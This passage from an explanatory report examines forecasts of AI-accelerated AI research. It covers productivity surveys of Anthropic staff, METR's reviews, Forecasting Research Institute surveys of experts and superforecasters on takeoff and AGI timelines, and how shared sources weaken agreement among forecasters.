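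| 2025 staff survey | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | fewer than 20 staff | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| March 2026 | about 130 staff, in a chat poll | 4 times |
| October 2026 | staff using emoji reactions | about 12 times |

The survey results look like an accelerating feedback loop, but the surveys used different samples and questions. In the smallest survey, a few large answers pulled the mean well above the median. METR also suspects that Anthropic's staff, when answering, think of all the tasks they now do with AI, including those they would never have done without it.

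In METR's survey, the gain in value was about half to two-thirds of the gain in speed. If the same were true at Anthropic, the fourfold gain of March 2026 would raise the value of work by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.7, which fits Kwa's best guess of 2.5. The twelvefold gain would raise it by a factor of about 5.6 to 8. But the ratio comes from other workplaces, and it probably falls as AI gets faster, because people then take on more low-value tasks.

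The staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered only 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a group that small, one answer changes the result by 6 percentage points. METR recommended a bigger sample, a wider choice of answers and different framing. After its own survey, METR also suggested asking managers, who may be less biased about how much AI adds to their employees' work.

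*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that staff at leading AI companies have an incentive to emphasize how much AI contributes. It also warns that even a real increase in automation may only maintain the current pace of progress, which is consistent with Jones's equation.

Self-reports would be more useful if researchers asked the same people the same questions every year. METR's respondents estimated the gain in value at 2x in March 2026 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. METR hopes to survey them again, which would show whether their later reports match their predictions.

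### Six years of progress in two

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, worked with METR on a pilot survey about the loop itself. METR (2025) published the results in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting many kinds of events.

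Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in effective compute, as Davidson did in his simulation. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

The participants then answered again, assuming that AI had already outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly changed, rising to 20.5 percent. METR concluded that AI performance at that level would settle most of the disagreement. The experts may already have expected AI to reach it, or thought that something else, such as a shortage of chips, would usually prevent the acceleration.

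Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18 percent, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. The gap remained when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to slow the effects, much as Kapoor and colleagues do.

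A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by about January 2027, so the deadline is now close. METR later estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace. Roughly, if the whole field had done the same in October 2025, and its old pace was that of 2018–2024, the first year would have brought two years' worth of progress. The second would have to bring four, for a total of six, so the pace would have to double again.

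Even that would not prove a runaway, because effective compute also rises when companies buy more chips. The participants thought chip supply was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and expected the fastest gains to come from improvements made after a model's main training.

The pilot had 18 participants, so its results are limited evidence of expert opinion in general. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the 20 and 8 percent figures when it describes how experts disagree about automated research, but the citation adds no evidence beyond what those 18 people thought in 2025.

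### The date depends on the milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It published its latest results on long-term progress, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in June 2026, based on answers from April and May. The table gives the median dates and average probabilities.

| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
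|---|---|---|
| AI completes 8-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time | 2030 | 2028 |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI matters as much as the rise of humans by 2040 | 11 percent | 8.5 percent |

The survey defined AGI as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Automating AI research requires much less. A company's models could do all its research while still being worse than good lawyers or therapists, so the survey's 2050 date is not a forecast of when a runaway could start.

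The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent probability. Someone who held both median views would therefore see only a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The experts were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be later than its arrival. Similar wording led to an error in the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on the panel, which the institute revised after readers pointed out that it had confused predictions about other panelists' opinions with predictions about AI.

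Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of humankind, so the last row is closest to his claim. The experts thought that outcome was less likely than AI mattering about as much by 2040 as electricity (35 percent) or agriculture (24 percent).

Some forecasts assign a separate date to each stage of a takeoff. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, written in 2025 to support a scenario of very fast progress, predicted an AI far better than the best human AI researchers in November 2027 (range May 2027 to 2034) and one far better than people at every mental task in April 2028 (range June 2027 to beyond 2100). The central dates are five months apart, but the ranges allow for either a hard takeoff or one lasting decades.

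Older surveys of AI researchers also showed how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the combined forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

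In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion. They described the argument that once AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Roughly half the respondents thought this argument had at least an even chance of being right. Their answers are now mainly of historical interest, because they had not seen AI agents do research.

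### Too early, then too late

The pioneers tended to expect too much too soon. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century, but none did. Vinge's deadline of 2030 has not yet passed.

Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted AI scores on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three, so the improvement was less dramatic than it looked. But the institute had already found that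 experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. While people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours by early 2027, well before the dates that either group gave.

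Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores did not necessarily underestimate the loop, because scores can rise faster than AI's usefulness in research. But people who follow AI research closely also underestimated how much it would speed up. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace of research had doubled.

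Greenblatt's forecast was far too low if METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is right, but only slightly too low if Tadepalli's is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with the outcomes of 38 questions. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, which gives little reason to prefer the pilot's 20 percent to its 8 percent. However, short-term questions are a weak test of judgment about runaway superhuman intelligence, which has no precedent.

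### When many people agree

Expert judgment is most useful where experts have information that others lack. For example, AI company staff work with unreleased models, and METR saw evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report. Good forecasters can also weigh growth models, experiments and company data together, although no formula combines them. Disagreements between forecasters are also useful when the forecasters name an observation that would change their minds, as the superforecasters did with month-long research projects.

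Experts still disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop on automated research where some observers saw AI's growing role as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

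If these people came to agree, that would be strong evidence only if they had reached their conclusions separately. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally reliable, and a share ρ (rho) of the variance in their errors comes from sources they all have in common. Their average is then as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Averaging more forecasts reduces the errors particular to each forecaster but not the errors they share. If the correlation ρ between any two forecasters' errors is one half, the average of a hundred forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

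People who study the loop share models, advice and evidence. Greenblatt's formula for combining labor and chips appears in both Kwa's and Tadepalli's calculations. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with modeling and two of AI 2027's authors for comments. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic, many readers shortened their forecasts, according to Mowshowitz. A survey taken that month might have shown a large shift in expert opinion, but much of the shift would have come from one report whose most informative evidence readers could not check. If a second team examined Anthropic's internal data and reached a similar estimate before reading METR's, that would be better confirmation than agreement from a hundred readers of the public version.
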